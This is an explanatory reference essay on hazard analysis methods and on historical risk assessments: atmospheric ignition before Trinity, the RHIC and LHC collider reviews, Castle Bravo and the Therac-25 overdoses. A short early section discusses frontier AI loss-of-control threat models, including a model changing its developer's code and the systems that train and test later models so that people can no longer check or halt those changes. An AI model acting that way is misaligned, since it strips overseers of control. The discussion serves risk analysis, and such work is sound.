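# Hazard analysis before deploying dangerous technologies, and whether frontier AI is a gamble

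## What a hazard analysis is, and what it means to call a deployment a gamble

Hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm, their causes, and how to prevent them. Engineers do it before the system goes into use. Their methods for calculating risk come from American missile and aerospace programmes of the early 1960s, according to *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely et al., 2002), a NASA guide. The nuclear industry adopted these methods after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

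Institutions have nonetheless deployed dangerous technologies after an analysis missed a hazard, rated it far too unlikely, or assessed it correctly but was overruled. People now disagree about whether the same is happening with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some call building and releasing these models a reckless bet, while others think that description is wrong. "Risk" and "gamble" each have several meanings, and much of the disagreement depends on which one a speaker has in mind.

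### Hazard, harm, risk and deep uncertainty

A hazard is a state of a system that, together with some conditions around it, can lead to harm. Harm is the loss itself, such as an injured driver or a wrecked car. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of a car with broken windscreen wipers. On a clear morning the fault makes no difference, but in light rain the driver may arrive late, and in heavy rain the driver may crash. A car that cannot clear its windscreen therefore carries a hazard even in sunshine. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, use the term more strictly. They would call a burnt-out wiper motor a cause and keep the word "hazard" for the condition of the whole car, because an analyst who starts from one part tends to overlook other ways of reaching the same condition.

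*Probabilistic risk analysis*, a glossary entry from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), defines risk by three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. An older definition treats risk as the expected value of the harm, which is the sum of the possible harms, each multiplied by its probability. *Definitions and Terminology*, a chapter on the vocabulary of safety, credits this definition to a 1711 paper by De Moivre. If broken wipers cause a crash on one drive in ten thousand, and a crash costs $20,000, the risk is $2 per drive. Multiplying discards information. One certain death and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths have the same expected value, so anyone who thinks those prospects differ will want to know more than the product.

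Deep uncertainty means that the evidence does not determine the probabilities at all. Suppose the driver moves to a valley with no weather records and buys a prototype car whose wipers nobody has tested. The hazard and the remedy, which is to test the wipers, are as clear as before, but the driver can no longer calculate the risk.

### How the methods work

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with a system's components. For each one, the analyst lists the ways it can fail, how often each failure occurs and how it affects the whole system. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of two amplifiers in parallel, each with a one in a thousand chance of failing. If every amplifier failure brought down the system, the system's chance of failing would be about two in a thousand. But 90% of amplifier failures are open circuits, which the other amplifier can compensate for, and excluding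 these lowers the estimate to two in ten thousand. However, FMEA covers failures only one at a time, so it omits the case in which both amplifiers fail open at the same time.

In a fault tree, the analyst picks one unwanted outcome, called the top event, and works backwards to the combinations of faults that would produce it. The tree connects these faults mainly with OR gates, which pass a fault upward if any input occurs, and AND gates, which do so only if all inputs occur.

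Here is a tree for the car, with invented figures. The top event is that the driver cannot see the road in heavy rain. An AND gate joins two branches: heavy rain falls during the drive (probability 0.05), and the wipers fail during it. Wiper failure sits above an OR gate with two inputs, a dead motor (0.001) and a blown fuse (0.002). If the two faults are independent:

P(wipers fail) = 0.001 + 0.002 − (0.001 × 0.002) = 0.002998

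If the rain and the wiper failure are independent too:

P(top event) = 0.05 × 0.002998 ≈ 0.00015

That is about one drive in 6,700, or once in 13 years for someone who drives 500 times a year. The tree is useful even before anyone trusts the numbers, because it shows that the fuse contributes twice as much as the motor and deserves attention first.

The earlier answer assumes that wiper failure and heavy rain are independent, but wipers work hardest in a storm. If they fail only in heavy rain, every wiper failure blinds the driver, and the top event is as likely as wiper failure itself. Its probability is then 0.002998, twenty times the earlier answer, even though no part has become less reliable. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn against wrongly assuming independence at AND gates in general.

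Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) combines many such trees to calculate how often to expect an accident. The NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* describes the method for reactors. The analyst starts from an initiating event, something that challenges the plant's normal operation, and maps the possible responses on a branching diagram called an event tree. At each branch a safety system works or fails, and the analyst uses a fault tree to estimate the probability of each outcome. Some paths end in safe recovery and others in a damaged core. The core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of the paths that damage the core. Further stages estimate how often radioactivity would escape and how it would affect people and land. The NRC dates the first full-scope use of these techniques to its Reactor Safety Study of October 1975. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, a PRA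 of the Space Shuttle can contain tens of thousands of accident sequences.

All of this works best when accidents begin with something breaking. Leveson and Thomas describe a day when rental cars brought the ferries of coastal Washington state to a standstill, even though every component worked as designed. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off, so the cars parked on the ferries were disabled when the ferries moved.

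Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to address accidents of this kind. The analyst names the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, then draws the system as a set of controllers (people, software, organisations) that issue commands and receive feedback. For each command, the analyst asks when it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong moment or to continue it for the wrong length of time. For instance, applying an aircraft's automatic brake is safe on landing but dangerous during take-off. The analyst then works out what could cause each unsafe command, such as bad feedback or a flawed requirement. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and others that they missed. They advocate the method, so independent comparisons would be stronger evidence. STPA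 is a worst-case method that yields no probabilities, so it can show that a hazard exists but not how likely it is.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Narrower claims support the main claim, and test results or analyses support the narrower claims, so a critic can challenge a particular step. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, argues that a safety case cannot give high assurance unless a systematic search for hazards came first, because otherwise nobody can be confident that the argument covers every significant risk.

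### Five tests of an adequate hazard analysis

No standards body issued the five tests below. They are a distillation, made for this reference, of the accident literature.

1. Was the search systematic? A fault tree contains only the faults that its analyst judged realistic, so a great deal depends on how the analyst went looking. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that the exercise is futile if it becomes a matter of filling in forms, and that no single person can survey a complex system. Mylius, reading AI developers' safety frameworks in 2025, found mentions of workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but no description of a systematic method.

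2. Were the probabilities grounded? The best source is the record of the same part in the same use, and the worst is a general handbook. In a sample of Shuttle data that Stamatelatos and colleagues print, the entry for a burst disk, a part designed to give way under excess pressure, puts its rate of external leakage at 2.55 in 100,000 per hour, beside a zero for recorded failures and another for exposure. The figure presumably came from similar parts or from expert judgement. The same handbook calls probabilities of one in a billion or lower "fictitious": they generally mean that the analyst has not found the likelier ways for the accident to happen.

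3. Was the analyst independent? Someone has to decide which faults are realistic enough to include. A person whose bonus or launch date depends on the answer has a reason to leave the awkward ones out, and may do so in perfectly good faith.

4. Could the result have stopped the deployment? Early in the Apollo programme somebody calculated the chance of getting astronauts to the moon and back, and the answer was unacceptably low. Stamatelatos and colleagues write that this discouraged NASA from further quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident of 1986. The programme went on, and it was the calculating that stopped.

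5. Did new evidence reopen the analysis? Leveson and Thomas cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. At that point the original estimate needed a fresh look, whatever care had gone into it.

These are tests of the analysis, so a technology can pass them all and still hurt people. A deployment that fails them can also turn out fine, which is one reason a good outcome is weak evidence that the decision to deploy was sound.

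### Four things people mean by "gamble"

People who call an AI deployment a gamble may mean that its outcome is uncertain, that the odds are unknown, that the losses could be irreversible, or that it puts other people at risk. Roulette, the textbook case of gambling, has only the first of these features. The player doesn't know where the ball will land, but he knows the odds exactly, can win the money back another night, and bets only his own chips.

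That one feature is an uncertain outcome. Every new drug, bridge and aircraft has one too, so calling a deployment a gamble would be a weak criticism if the word meant only that.

Unknown odds are more serious. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why nobody can yet calculate the probability that people lose control of an AI system. There is no established way to break the path to such an event into steps that an analyst could put numbers on. No catastrophic case has occurred, so there is no base rate to use. And tests of what models are inclined to do, as opposed to what they are able to do, are still too immature to supply the inputs. This deep uncertainty supports neither a developer's claim that the risk is negligible nor a critic's claim that it is high.

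Sometimes people call a deployment a gamble because the loss could not be undone. A company can survive a failed product, and a city can rebuild after a fire. Most technologies became safe through trial and error, but that would not work for an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, because nobody could learn from the mistake and try again.

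The last meaning concerns who bears the risk. A climber on an untried rock face accepts unknown odds and a possible irreversible loss, but few people object, because the life at risk is her own. A bus driver with bad brakes is in a different position, even if the odds are better, because he also puts his passengers at risk. Hazard analysis can hide this difference. In STPA, the stakeholders choose which losses to count. In their analysis of a generic AI company, Carlucci and colleagues deliberately count losses from the company's perspective to keep the analysis manageable. They acknowledge that this appears to understate the stakes, since society is also a stakeholder. An analysis can therefore be thorough about the losses it counts and still leave out most of the people who would bear the harm.

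When critics accused AI companies in 2026 of gambling with our lives, they were drawing mainly on the last two meanings. The reply that all progress involves uncertainty does not address that accusation. The critics still have to show that a loss on that scale is a real possibility, since being new and hard to calculate does not by itself make an activity reckless.

### Which act is the gamble?

Training is the long computation that produces a frontier model. Few people outside the company are exposed to its risks at this stage, unless the model can already reach outside systems or someone steals the trained model.

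The company's own staff then start to use the model, often before the public has heard of it. Carlucci and colleagues treat this internal use as having its own hazards, because the model may be able to change the company's code, its infrastructure and perhaps the systems that train and test later models. They fear that people could lose the ability to reliably check, reverse or halt those changes in time to prevent serious harm. They think this could happen gradually, without a dramatic failure, which is also why they don't use fault trees, which must start from a clearly identifiable event. A hazard analysis scheduled for the launch date comes too late to address the hazards of internal use.

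Releasing a model opens it to millions of users, some of them malicious. A company can later withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), it cannot recall other people's copies.

Building systems far beyond human ability is different from releasing today's models. Nobody has such a system to examine, so there is no record of failures, and the talk of extinction is mostly about building one. Someone can consistently regard releasing today's models as an ordinary commercial risk and pursuing vastly superhuman ones as indefensible. But people disagree about whether the two can be separated this way. If each model helps to build the next, and competition makes it hard to stop, an early step already commits people to much of the later risk. If each step instead yields evidence about the next, and companies can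 act on it, a careful person would go ahead in stages.

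## Calculations made before experiments that might have ended the world

Going ahead in stages works only if people survive the early stages. A few times, physicists have planned an experiment whose worst imagined outcome was the end of life on Earth. They couldn't check for that outcome by running the experiment, so they had to settle the question by calculation first.

### Could an atomic bomb ignite the air?

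In July 1942 a small group of physicists met in Berkeley to discuss nuclear weapons. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among them. Teller wanted to use a fission bomb, which splits heavy atoms, to set off fusion, in which light atoms join together and release far more energy. He asked whether a bomb that could ignite fusion in a tank of fuel could also ignite it in the nitrogen in the air. Each fusion would heat the surrounding air and cause more fusion, and the reaction might spread around the planet.

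J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to run the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took a train to Chicago to warn Arthur Compton, who led the project's work there, of the danger. Wiescher and Langanke write in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024) that the two men concluded they needed more experiments to rule it out. Bethe, meanwhile, calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could overcome their electrical repulsion and react. He recalled finding it "just incredibly unlikely" in a 1991 interview, which Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

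The fullest account of the physics is a Los Alamos report, LA-602, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. They compared how fast fusion would add energy to a region of hot air with how fast the region would lose energy as radiation. The burning can spread if the gain exceeds the loss at some temperature and a bomb heats enough air to that temperature, but it dies out if the loss is always larger.

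When two nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough, they can react and release energy. The most energetic of the likely reactions produces a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) and releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), whereas chemical burning releases about one electronvolt per atom. The alpha particle transfers its energy to nearby nuclei, which keeps the air hot.

The hot nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, which give off X-rays when they swerve past a nucleus. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they escape and carry that energy away.

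Nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed the worst case, in which nuclei that came within touching distance always reacted and every reaction released the full 17.7 MeV. Even so, Wiescher and Langanke report, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which the three men called the "safety factor", shrank as the air got hotter. Its lowest value was about 1.6, according to a comment by the historian Alex Wellerstein reproduced in Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (2023). At that temperature, a fusion rate about 1.6 times the assumed rate would have balanced the losses.

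No bomb could heat the air to the dangerous temperature, which Wellerstein reads as many tens of billions of degrees Fahrenheit, compared with tens of millions at the centre of the Sun. The bomb would also have to heat a large volume. Alpha particles from the reaction travel about 57 metres through air, so they would carry their energy out of a much smaller fireball before it could help sustain the reaction. Heating a sphere of that radius would take about 1.5 million kilograms of fissile material, even if all of it fissioned and all the energy went into the air. The report estimated that at most 1% of a fission bomb's energy might actually do so.

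Konopinski, Marvin and Teller thought it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they couldn't exclude a more complicated form of burning than the one they had analysed. They added that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere on a catastrophic scale. They called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and its experimental basis poor.

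In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure fusion rates that LA-602 had assumed, and Wiescher and Langanke report that the measured rates were lower. In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked Gregory Breit's group to redo the analysis from first principles, and they reached essentially the same conclusion. In the 1970s, according to Wellerstein, scientists at Livermore asked what it would take to ignite the planet. They found that ignition would require the oceans to contain twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they do, as well as a bomb far beyond anything anyone could build.

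### Did the calculations come before the test?

The first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test, took place on 16 July 1945. Teller and Konopinski's report LA-602 dates from August 1946, more than a year later, so nobody at Trinity could have relied on it. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) places their report about six months before the test, which is wrong if it means LA-602.

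They did have earlier calculations. Bethe had done his in 1942, and he told Horgan that Teller later put Konopinski on the problem at Los Alamos. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an unpublished report in 1943, though it is unclear how closely its reasoning matched LA-602. In October 1945 Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the conclusions at that time relied on longer extrapolations from known facts.

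Bethe remembered no such doubts. He said in 1991 that it had been "absolutely clear" beforehand that the test would not cause a catastrophe, and that he had worried that morning that the bomb might fizzle. Wellerstein suspects that Bethe was tired of the subject by then and played down how much concern had remained in 1945. This seems plausible, since Bethe was recalling events from almost fifty years earlier and had been publicly rebutting the story since the 1970s.

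### Compton's "three in a million"

The best-known number in this story comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 interview with Compton for *The American Weekly*. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes Buck as writing that Compton would have stopped the project if the chances of destroying the Earth were more than about three in a million. Calculation then "proved the figures slightly less", and the work continued. Horgan's articles change this limit to one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

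Nobody has produced a calculation that yields anything like Compton's figure. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Kent (2003) found no probability in LA-602, nor any result from which to derive one. In 2000, Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary. Bethe thought that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". He had earlier written that Buck "completely misunderstood" Compton. But Compton lived for three years after the interview appeared and, as far as Kent knows, never corrected it, though it made him look willing to gamble with everyone's life. Kent infers that Compton probably did say what Buck reported.

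The figure is thus second-hand evidence of how much risk one leader of the project would tolerate, and it is no evidence of how large the risk was. AI Impacts multiply it by the world population of 1945, about 2.3 billion, to get roughly 7,000 expected deaths. (The physicist Max Tegmark has since borrowed Compton's name for the "Compton constant", the probability that humans lose control of a very powerful AI.)

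Bethe wrote in 1976 that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". Wiescher and Langanke argue, however, that without measured fusion rates, physicists before Trinity could not deem ignition impossible.

Both can be right, because Bethe was describing nature and they were describing the evidence available in 1945. If Bethe's reasoning was sound, ignition was impossible, so the only remaining probability was that his reasoning was wrong. Similarly, a large number is either prime or not, but someone who checks it by hand may make an arithmetic error.

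### Castle Bravo

Nine years after Trinity, American weapon designers did get a calculation badly wrong. They expected Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954, to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, *Probing the Improbable*, 2008). Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

The mistake concerned the fuel, which contained two forms of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6 to help produce the explosion and treated lithium-7 as inert. But the fast neutrons in the explosion broke up lithium-7 too, which made extra fusion fuel. Ord and colleagues write that lithium-7 contributed most of the energy. The designers understood the underlying nuclear physics but had left the lithium-7 reaction out of their model.

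The Bravo miscalculation is worrying for anyone who relies on the ignition analysis, because it came from the same weapons programme and the designers knew the stakes were high. But the two groups handled ignorance differently. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller didn't know how often nitrogen fused, so they used the highest rate they considered reasonable. The Bravo designers assumed lithium-7 would contribute nothing, but leaving something out is only cautious if including it would have made the result look safer.

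The Bravo yield was roughly two to four times the prediction. An error of that size in the fusion rate would have eliminated a safety factor of 1.6 but made little difference to the enormous shortfall in heating, so the ignition argument was safest where it relied on that shortfall.

### The collider reviews

In 1999 the press reported that a new machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), might destroy the planet. It would smash atomic nuclei together at almost the speed of light. Brookhaven's director asked a committee of physicists to review the danger, and physicists connected with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, wrote their own review.

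The first concern was that a collision might make a black hole. The second was that empty space may not be in its lowest energy state. If so, a violent enough collision might tip it into a lower one, and the change would spread at the speed of light and leave nothing alive.

Both reviews dealt mainly with "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that contain a type of quark absent from ordinary atoms. According to Kent, a disaster would require this strange matter to be stable, and to be stable with a negative charge, so that it attracted ordinary nuclei. RHIC would have to produce some. A lump would then have to survive being slowed down in surrounding matter, and go on to absorb nuclei until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists generally found the theoretical arguments against the first three conditions convincing.

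The reviewers also wanted evidence that didn't depend on theory alone, so they looked at cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been striking the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with far more energy than any collider can produce. If such collisions were dangerous, the Moon should have been destroyed long ago. Its long survival puts an upper limit on the chance that any one collision would destroy it.

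But a cosmic ray that hits the Moon sends its debris onward at high speed, while two beams that collide head-on can leave debris almost at rest. A slow strangelet would be more likely to interact with the matter around it. Dar and colleagues, in the CERN-linked review, therefore considered cosmic rays that collide in open space. Any slow strangelets from those collisions would eventually end up in newly forming stars and destroy them, and astronomers would see more exploding stars than they do.

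Such evidence allowed each review to put an upper limit on the risk, but not to show that it was zero. The table gives these limits for RHIC's planned ten years of operation, with the expected number of deaths if the true risk equalled the limit and 6 billion people were alive.

| Review and case | Upper bound on the risk | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Busza and colleagues (Brookhaven), most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
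| Busza and colleagues, least cautious assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Dar and colleagues, slow destruction of the Earth | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Dar and colleagues, main bound | 2 in 100 million | 120 |

Dar and colleagues called their result "a safe and stringent upper bound". Kent argues that nobody should have accepted it as sufficient reassurance. Nobody would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, he says, and a small risk of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain loss of the same expected number of lives. He also caught an error in their claim that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. Their main bound allows a risk of 2 in a billion per year, which adds up to one expected catastrophe over that period.

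To find a better standard, Kent looked at British rules for nuclear waste. Under these rules, the yearly risk of certain accidents, which might typically kill about five people, should be below one in a million. Killing 6 billion people is about a billion times worse, so a consistent limit would be about a billion times lower, or one in 10^15 a year. Kent then tried counting future people. If 10 billion people live at any one time, each for a century, over the next billion years, destroying the Earth would mean losing 10^17 lives, and the acceptable risk would fall to one in 10^22 a year.

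Alvaro de Rujula, who led the CERN panel, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Another objection is that Kent's standard ignores benefits. Kent concedes that fundamental physics may one day save many lives and that a fair comparison would count that possibility. But he replies that a benefit can justify a risk without making it negligible, and the public had heard that the risk was negligible. He also stresses that a bound is different from an estimate. If current physics is correct, the risk from strangelets was zero.

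Kent's complaint about procedure is harder to answer. In the first version of their review, Busza and colleagues said that even bounds as weak as one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised this, they withdrew the phrase, declined to say what level of risk was acceptable, and relied on the theoretical arguments. As Kent understands it, the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the first version, and he knows of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek approval again. In terms of the five tests, new evidence led to a revised analysis but not to a review of the decision. Brookhaven, which wanted to run the machine, had also chosen the reviewers. Kent would have preferred experts with no stake in the machine, working to a risk limit agreed in advance.

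In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out another gap that nobody had noticed, which was that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if collisions destroyed most planets, anyone studying the question would be on a planet that survived and would see the same reassuring history. They corrected for this using estimates of when planets formed, and put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year, which was more reassuring than the original bound.

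### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues drew a general point from cases like these. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the probability assuming the report's reasoning is correct. Someone deciding whether to run the experiment needs the overall probability, which has to account for the possibility that the reasoning is wrong.

Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. The argument is either sound or unsound, so the catastrophe can happen in two ways, whose probabilities add up:

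P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. For the first term that is P(X|A) × P(A), where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. Doing the same for the second term gives:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The report supplies only P(X|A), here one in a billion. Say that the argument looks very solid and has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong. The formula needs one more number, the chance of catastrophe if the argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues suppose that this is also one in a thousand, because most mistakes in a safety report don't mean that the world is about to end. Then:

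P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001001

The result is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term. If the catastrophe did happen, by far the most likely explanation would be a mistake in the report.

This correction matters only for very small probabilities. If the estimated chance of disaster is 10%, the same allowance for error barely changes it. The correction also depends heavily on the assumed chance of catastrophe if the argument is faulty. If that were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total would be about two in a billion, and the report's estimate would have been nearly right.

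Ord and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error in scientific arguments: errors of model, theory and calculation. Castle Bravo was a failure of the model. Failures of theory are more fundamental. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it from within. An example of a calculation error is the mix-up between imperial and metric units that caused NASA to lose a Mars probe in 1999.

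They estimated overall error rates from retracted papers. Journals had withdrawn about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. Under a statistical model, the rate would be between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They treat this as a minimum rate of serious flaws, since plenty of flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. In hospitals, where a slip can kill someone, about 1 to 2% of drug administrations involved a wrong dose.

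None of these figures comes from a sample of catastrophe assessments. Biomedicine differs from nuclear physics, many of the statistical errors were trivial, and a panel of physicists has more time to check its calculations than a nurse on a ward does. Given this evidence, one in a thousand is a reasonable guess for the chance of a serious flaw, and one in a billion is very hard to believe. The Dar review took about 30 steps to reach its bound. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which is more than a million times the yearly risk the review reported.

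There is much less evidence about the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues show how much this chance matters for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's more powerful machine. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running it, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the overall risk must stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of disaster given an error must then be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume such a low figure without a substantive argument.

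A physicist could argue that disaster would be unlikely even if the cosmic-ray calculation were wrong. The mistake would remove some evidence of safety, but it wouldn't make strange matter stable or give it a negative charge, and every other condition for the disaster would still have to hold. This is a good reason to think the probability is small, though it doesn't show how small. The argument is weaker if the mistake lies in the basic theory, since the physicist would be using the same theory to judge the other conditions.

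One objection to this approach is that its formula might forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove with complete certainty that doing so won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no known way for a dropped pencil to do this, so holding on to it is just as likely to cause disaster and the risks cancel out. In the collider case, someone had proposed a specific way the machine could cause disaster, and not running it would avoid that risk.

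They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and people should take reports at face value, the 10% chance that they were right would still raise an estimate of one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

Experts still quote extremely small figures. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who co-wrote the main study of black holes at the LHC, spoke at a conference of probabilities below one in 10^40. Such a figure may fairly summarize what the physics implies if the physics is right, but it is not credible as an overall probability, because it leaves practically no room for the physicists to have made a mistake.

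Steven Giddings and Mangano took a better approach in the study itself, giving no probability and making three arguments in sequence. They argued first that any black hole the LHC produced would evaporate almost at once. If it didn't, they argued, it would probably keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have shown charged black holes to be harmless. Finally, they argued that if a black hole were both stable and neutral, either it would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet has left, or black holes like it would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this design because each argument covers part of the risk that remains if the one before it fails.

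The gain is largest when the arguments are independent. If each of two arguments had a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, and their errors were unrelated, the chance of both being wrong would be one in a million. Kent had already warned that the safety arguments for RHIC might not be independent, because the cosmic-ray bounds rest on theoretical assumptions of their own, so a surprise in the theory could undermine both arguments at once.

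## What accident investigations found about the analysis that came before

After an accident, investigators look for mistakes in the hazard analysis that came before it. They read the memos, question the engineers and compare what the analysts expected with what the machine did. RHIC's safety review never needed this kind of inquiry, because the disaster it considered did not happen. Four well-documented cases concern a radiotherapy machine, a Space Shuttle, a nuclear power station and an airliner. They show how hazard analyses fail, but they can't show how often, because nobody holds an inquiry when nothing goes wrong.

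### Therac-25: a fault tree without the software

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, built the Therac-25 to treat cancer with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, the machine fires electrons at a target, which takes about 100 times the beam current of electron treatment. A turntable moves the right equipment into the beam's path for each treatment. If the strong beam comes on while the turntable is in the wrong position, nothing spreads or weakens it before it reaches the patient.

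Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave six people massive radiation overdoses. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files. The previous model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam from turning on in an unsafe state. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these in the Therac-25 and relied on software for much of their function. One programmer had written that software over several years, building on code begun in 1972 for an older machine.

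AECL carried out a fault tree safety analysis in March 1983, some months after the machine had gone on sale. The analysts assumed that testing had reduced the number of programming errors, and they left out any that remained. They counted only computer errors caused by broken hardware or random electrical disturbances. They also noted that software doesn't wear out, but a programming error is present from the first day and takes effect whenever the right conditions arise.

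The analysts put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, and the probability that it would select the wrong mode at 1 in 250 million. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number. The smaller one is well inside the range that NASA's fault tree handbook calls fictitious.

The first known overdose took place in Marietta, Georgia. A typical treatment delivers about 200 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), but the hospital's physicist later estimated that this patient had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads. He asked AECL whether the machine could fire without spreading its beam, and three days later AECL's engineers told him it could not.

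Seven weeks after that, a machine in Hamilton, Ontario, stopped repeatedly while treating a woman and displayed "no dose" each time. The operator kept pressing the key to proceed, which was standard practice. An AECL technician later estimated that she had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads. AECL suspected a fault in a switch that reported the turntable's position, but its engineers couldn't reproduce it. The company modified the switch system and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. The clinic's consultant and the Canadian radiation regulator wanted a separate device to check the turntable, but AECL did not fit one at the time.

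The unsupported figure for the improvement in safety then helped to hide the next accident. In December 1985 a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn on her hip. Hospital staff considered several explanations and X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. Their physicist later wrote that they hadn't believed the accelerator could have malfunctioned, given such an improvement in safety. AECL had also told them that an overdose was impossible and that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although it knew about the Hamilton accident.

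The cause came to light after an accident in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986. An operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed her mistake and changed it to "e" for electron. The software needed about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and a programming error made it ignore changes during most of that time. Because she made the correction quickly, the turntable moved to the electron position but the beam kept its X-ray settings. The intense beam overwhelmed the detectors, so the screen showed an underdose and the message "Malfunction 54". The operator could not see or hear the patient because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. She pressed the key to proceed, and the beam struck him again as he was trying to get up. He died five months later.

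AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine and found nothing. Less than a week after the clinic put it back into service, a second man received an overdose in the same way and died within three weeks. The clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator and practised typing until he could produce the error at will. AECL could reproduce it only after he explained how fast to type.

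The Therac-20 contained the same programming error that killed patients treated with the Therac-25, but it had protective circuits that the Therac-25 lacked. At the University of Chicago, a physicist had noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses whenever a new class of students started to use it. The students made unusual edits that set off the error, and the circuits kept the beam from coming on.

A different programming error caused another overdose at Yakima in January 1987. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that software alone couldn't make the machine safe, and recommended in February that hospitals stop using it for routine treatment until AECL had fixed it. AECL's second safety analysis, described in *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, gave every software failure a rate of 1 in 10,000 per hour. That number is also hard to defend,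 because it treats all software errors as equally likely. But AECL also hired an outside consultant to inspect the most dangerous parts of the code. The consultant couldn't reach high confidence in two of them, so AECL eventually added hardware interlocks that worked without the computer.

The 1983 analysis fails all five tests. AECL left out the part of the machine most responsible for safety and gave no basis for its probabilities. There is no sign that anyone outside AECL checked the result before hospitals used the machine, and the FDA required only a notice that the machine was equivalent to one already on the market. The analysis came too late to stop the launch, and AECL properly reopened it only after regulators and users forced it to. Leveson and Turner cite a proposal by a medical physicist, J.A. Rawlinson, for an independent panel to analyse every new type of accelerator before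 its first use, which would have addressed several of these failures.

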